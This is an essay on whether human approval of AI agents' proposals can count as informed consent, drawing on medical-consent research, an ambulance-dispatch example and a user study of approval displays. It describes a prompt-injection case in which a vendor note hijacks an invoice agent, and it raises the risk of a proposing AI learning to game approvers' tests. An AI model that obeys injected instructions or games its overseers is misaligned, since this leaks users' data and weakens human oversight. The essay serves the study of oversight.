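O'Neill (2001) explains in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that consent attaches to a particular description of an act and doesn't carry over to its implications, consequences or finer details. A person can agree to a genetic test without agreeing to receive bad news. Likewise, the deputy head agreed to hold four ambulances back, but did not thereby agree to slower help in the north.

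A standard for such aids could fill some of the gaps by requiring every aid to show the worst-affected group and the longest waits, which would reveal the northern district and the nine-minute calls. But it couldn't require an author to list a harm that nobody had thought of. Reducing a proposal to stated facts therefore works best for familiar kinds of decisions, where people have already learned which facts matter.

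### True and complete facts

The author of a medical decision aid can take the facts from trials that other people ran, but in the ambulance example, the figures for the new policy come from the system that proposed it.

Two cases show why a comprehension test can't make up for this. In a later article, also called *Informed Consent*, Millum and Bromwich imagine a researcher testing a drug with four risks, A to D. In one case, she knows only about A and B, discloses both, and warns that there may be others. In the other, she also knows about C but gives the same explanation. The participant understands everything he hears in both cases, and he would get the same score on any quiz. Yet his consent seems valid when she didn't know about C and invalid when she kept it from him. Millum and Bromwich conclude that disclosure is mainly meant to prevent a kind of illegitimate control, and that producing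 understanding is secondary.

The same could happen in the city. The aid may have omitted the slower response in the north because the simulation never broke its results down by district, or because it did and someone left the figure out. The deputy head would give the same answers either way, so her score can't show whether anyone withheld information from her.

A proposal can also omit something without its author choosing to. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent told to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file. It then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all fine and everything in the request is true, but approving it would send data the user had said not to send.

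The best reply is to have someone independent write the aid. An author paid by the proposer's developer could steer the approver using only true statements, as a leaflet writer can by choosing between relative and absolute risks. An independent author could ask for the complete simulation output, look for groups the proposal would make worse off, and have the system produce its best plan for a different aim, such as keeping the longest wait as short as possible. Such plans would give the approver real alternatives instead of weak ones chosen to make the proposal look good.

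*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends, under its principle of legibility, that developers build interfaces that explain an agent's plans and choice of tools in terms reviewers can understand, instead of just listing its actions in a log. This would help with cases like the invoices, but the explanation would be less independent because it would still come from the company that built the agent.

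Specialists can do the technical part. An analyst could replay last year's calls under the new policy and certify the figures, leaving the deputy head to decide whether faster help for some justifies longer waits for others. Patients already rely on this division of labor, since nobody expects them to check the survival statistics. The city could also try the policy in two districts for three months, which would replace some of the forecasts with measurements. Both approaches work well for a large, reversible decision like this one. A short trial is less useful when the harm is rare, slow to appear or permanent.

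Independent work of this kind is expensive. A good decision aid for breast cancer surgery spreads its cost over thousands of patients, whereas the city would use its ambulance aid once. A second AI system could write aids cheaply, but it might overlook the same problems as the AI that made the proposal, especially if the same company had trained both.

### Who sets the test

The researchers in the Botswana trial wanted participants, but they still turned away people who failed the quiz twice. An organization that uses AI agents has a similar interest in approvers passing, because every failure delays work. Approvers may also want to pass so they can clear their queues. If the developer trains the proposing AI on approvals, the AI may learn to write explanations that help people pass the test without helping them judge the plan.

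In Faden and Beauchamp's second meaning of informed consent, consent is "effective" when it satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature, a witness or a one-day waiting period. Institutions can easily monitor such rules, but a person can satisfy them without autonomously authorizing anything. A required quiz could become another such rule. It could even do harm, because on their account someone who authorizes an act takes on some responsibility for it. An approver who passed a weak test might get the blame for a plan she had no real chance of judging.

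Experts can relax their own standard for understanding when they learn how many people fail to meet it. Millum and Bromwich describe a study in which a panel agreed on the facts that people must understand before giving samples to a biobank, which stores biological material for research. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants didn't understand all of these facts, even after a review and a second test. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who had missed them. The panel may have been right to relax the standard, since some of the facts may not have been essential. But an organization with 200 AI proposals waiting for approval would be under more pressure to do the same.

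An outside body could write the questions and keep the results. It would also need to check its answer key, since the mistranslated question in Botswana went unnoticed even though nobody gained from the error. It could also mix in proposals with planted faults and record how often approvers refuse them, which a quiz can't measure.

### Two hundred proposals a day

In the Veterans trial, repeat back added 2.6 minutes to each consent discussion, which is very little before an operation. But an approver who handles 200 proposals a day would spend 520 minutes, or 8.7 hours, on repeat back alone, in addition to the time needed to read the proposals and think about them. In a hospital, that time would be divided among 200 patients. Automating the teach-back wouldn't save the approver this time, because she would still have to answer.

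This problem is central to the case against mandated disclosure, meaning laws that make experts give standard information to the people who deal with them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that it regularly fails in areas from loans to medical consent. It works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, experts explain them properly, and people notice, understand, remember and use them.

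They doubt that simpler language can fix this, because technical words express complex ideas briefly and replacing them makes the text longer. Readers may also lack the background to interpret a fact. In one study they cite, people choosing a health plan took a high rate of hospital stays for pneumonia as a sign of generous coverage, when it actually indicated missed vaccinations.

Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, adds what he calls the accumulation problem. A US regulator designed a clearer mortgage form that did well in tests, but it is only one of at least 50 forms, often totaling more than 100 pages, that borrowers receive at a closing. Each disclosure leaves less attention for the others, and the officials who design it rarely consider this.

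The trials of decision aids count against the strongest version of this critique. Ben-Shahar writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed", yet well-made aids raise knowledge by about 12 points. But he and Schneider are criticizing standard information that the law forces on everyone, and they don't claim that information never helps. The Alliance trial, in which only 44% of women in the aid group opened the aid, fits their view that disclosure depends on a series of steps that can easily fail. The accumulation problem is especially relevant to AI approvals, because a patient usually faces one major decision at a time, whereas an approver may get the equivalent of a mortgage closing's paperwork every day.

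One answer is to check a sample thoroughly. The same 8.7 hours would allow 26 minutes for each of 20 proposals. If 10 of the day's 200 proposals were faulty, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about two days in three. A recurring fault would probably turn up within a week, if the checks could detect it. But on an average day, nine of the ten faulty proposals would go ahead. A single catastrophic proposal would have a 90% chance of going unchecked, so sampling suits small, reversible actions.

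Serious actions would need a full check every time. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggests in the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that AI systems should ask for approval before large transactions or decisions that significantly affect someone, such as firing them. Schulman also expects a lot of pressure to drop the requirement because it slows things down. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that how closely software practitioners monitored agents depended partly on how much time they had and how tired they were.

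Someone also has to decide which actions are serious. The Singapore Consensus gives that job to the organization that deploys the agent, while *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* calls the right threshold an open question. The invoice file would have looked routine under almost any threshold based on the type of action. Time is much less of an obstacle for a single large decision like the ambulance plan, since a city can spend several weeks on it.

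### Approving goals and limits

An approver could save time by agreeing to goals and limits in advance and leaving the methods to the AI system. Faden and Beauchamp allow for this, since they say a person can authorize someone to act within general guidelines as well as to carry out a specific procedure. They add that a patient could even autonomously authorize a doctor to make all the medical decisions.

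Hossain and colleagues provide some evidence that people can check actions against a limit. Each of their 80 volunteers used one of four displays to approve or refuse 12 actions by an agent, half of which would have broken the user's instructions.

| What the display showed | Comprehension | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 57.1% | 55.0% | 91.7% |
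| The exact details of the action as well | 67.9% | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 76.7% | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 81.7% | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Approval of forbidden actions was about 31 points lower with the fullest display than with the simplest, while approval of legitimate actions was only six points lower. People were better at telling the two apart, which few of the experiments on judging an AI's answers achieved. One likely reason is that the two fuller displays, like the LSAT questions, gave participants every fact they needed.

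The advantage of rearranging the facts is less certain. After adjustment, it was 7.9 points, with an interval from 19.7 points fewer forbidden approvals to 3.8 points more. Each display had only 20 users. The results are group averages, so they don't show that the people who understood more were the ones who refused. The displays also used a record of events that the agent couldn't alter and that was assumed to be correct. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden actions.

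For the ambulance plan, the deputy head could set limits like these:

- In every district, the share of life-threatening calls reached within eight minutes may fall by no more than two points.
- The slowest tenth of those calls may not take longer than they do now.
- The software may not change how staff classify calls.
- If the service's own records show a breach for two weeks, the old policy returns automatically.

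She could understand all of these without knowing how the software positions ambulances, and the first limit would stop the harm in the north. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends a similar arrangement for software agents, in which permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and the boundaries stay in place when the agent changes its plan.

Like the decision aid, limits cover only harms that someone foresaw. The limit on the slowest calls exists because somebody noticed what an eight-minute target could do. But the service can keep checking limits against real events after the plan begins, which a single approval doesn't allow.

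### Plans that nobody can follow

An analyst with the data and a few weeks could follow the ambulance plan. Some alignment researchers worry about future systems whose plans no human could follow, however much time they had. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores this problem by imagining that ants had somehow got humans to serve them.

In one story, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognize. When a fungus strikes, they lead infected ants away from the colony, but they aren't allowed to develop a treatment, and many colonies collapse. Requiring an approver to understand every action can rule out useful actions in this way. In another story, the humans are free to choose their methods and get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten the ants. So they breed anteaters on huge farms, release them beside the colonies, and kill them. The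 ants couldn't have ruled this out in advance, because they have no concept of a farm. Approving goals and limits would fail in the same way if a system had options that people couldn't imagine.

Conitzer also considers letting the humans work out what the ants would want if they understood. A council debates this, but its members disagree about how to interpret the ants' wishes, and the question may have no answer. Conitzer finds no completely satisfactory solution. The argument assumes an AI system as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, so it doesn't apply to most of what agents propose today. Where it does apply, neither decision aids nor teach-back would work, because no human could write the aid or mark the answers.

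Others are more comfortable with such a future. The forum post *What Success Might Look Like* describes the head of an AI company who can't understand the details of her company's work, while an AI assistant looks after her and carries out her plans. She could still approve broad aims, but her approval of a particular step wouldn't be evidence that the step was sound.

*Contentment is not consent*, an article on disability law, discusses a case of Dougherty's in which a patient and a medic share no language. However much goodwill there is between them, valid consent is impossible, so the medic has to justify the treatment openly by the patient's interests. By the same reasoning, if no approver can follow a plan, the people responsible for it would have to defend it with evidence that it serves those it affects, such as results from small trials, rather than rely on a signature.

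The same article argues, however, that an objection has force even when the person couldn't have given valid consent. The Stanford entry notes that doctors generally may not force treatment on a competent patient who refuses it because of a simple misunderstanding. An approver who doesn't understand a plan can therefore still stop it, though she will sometimes block one that would have saved lives.
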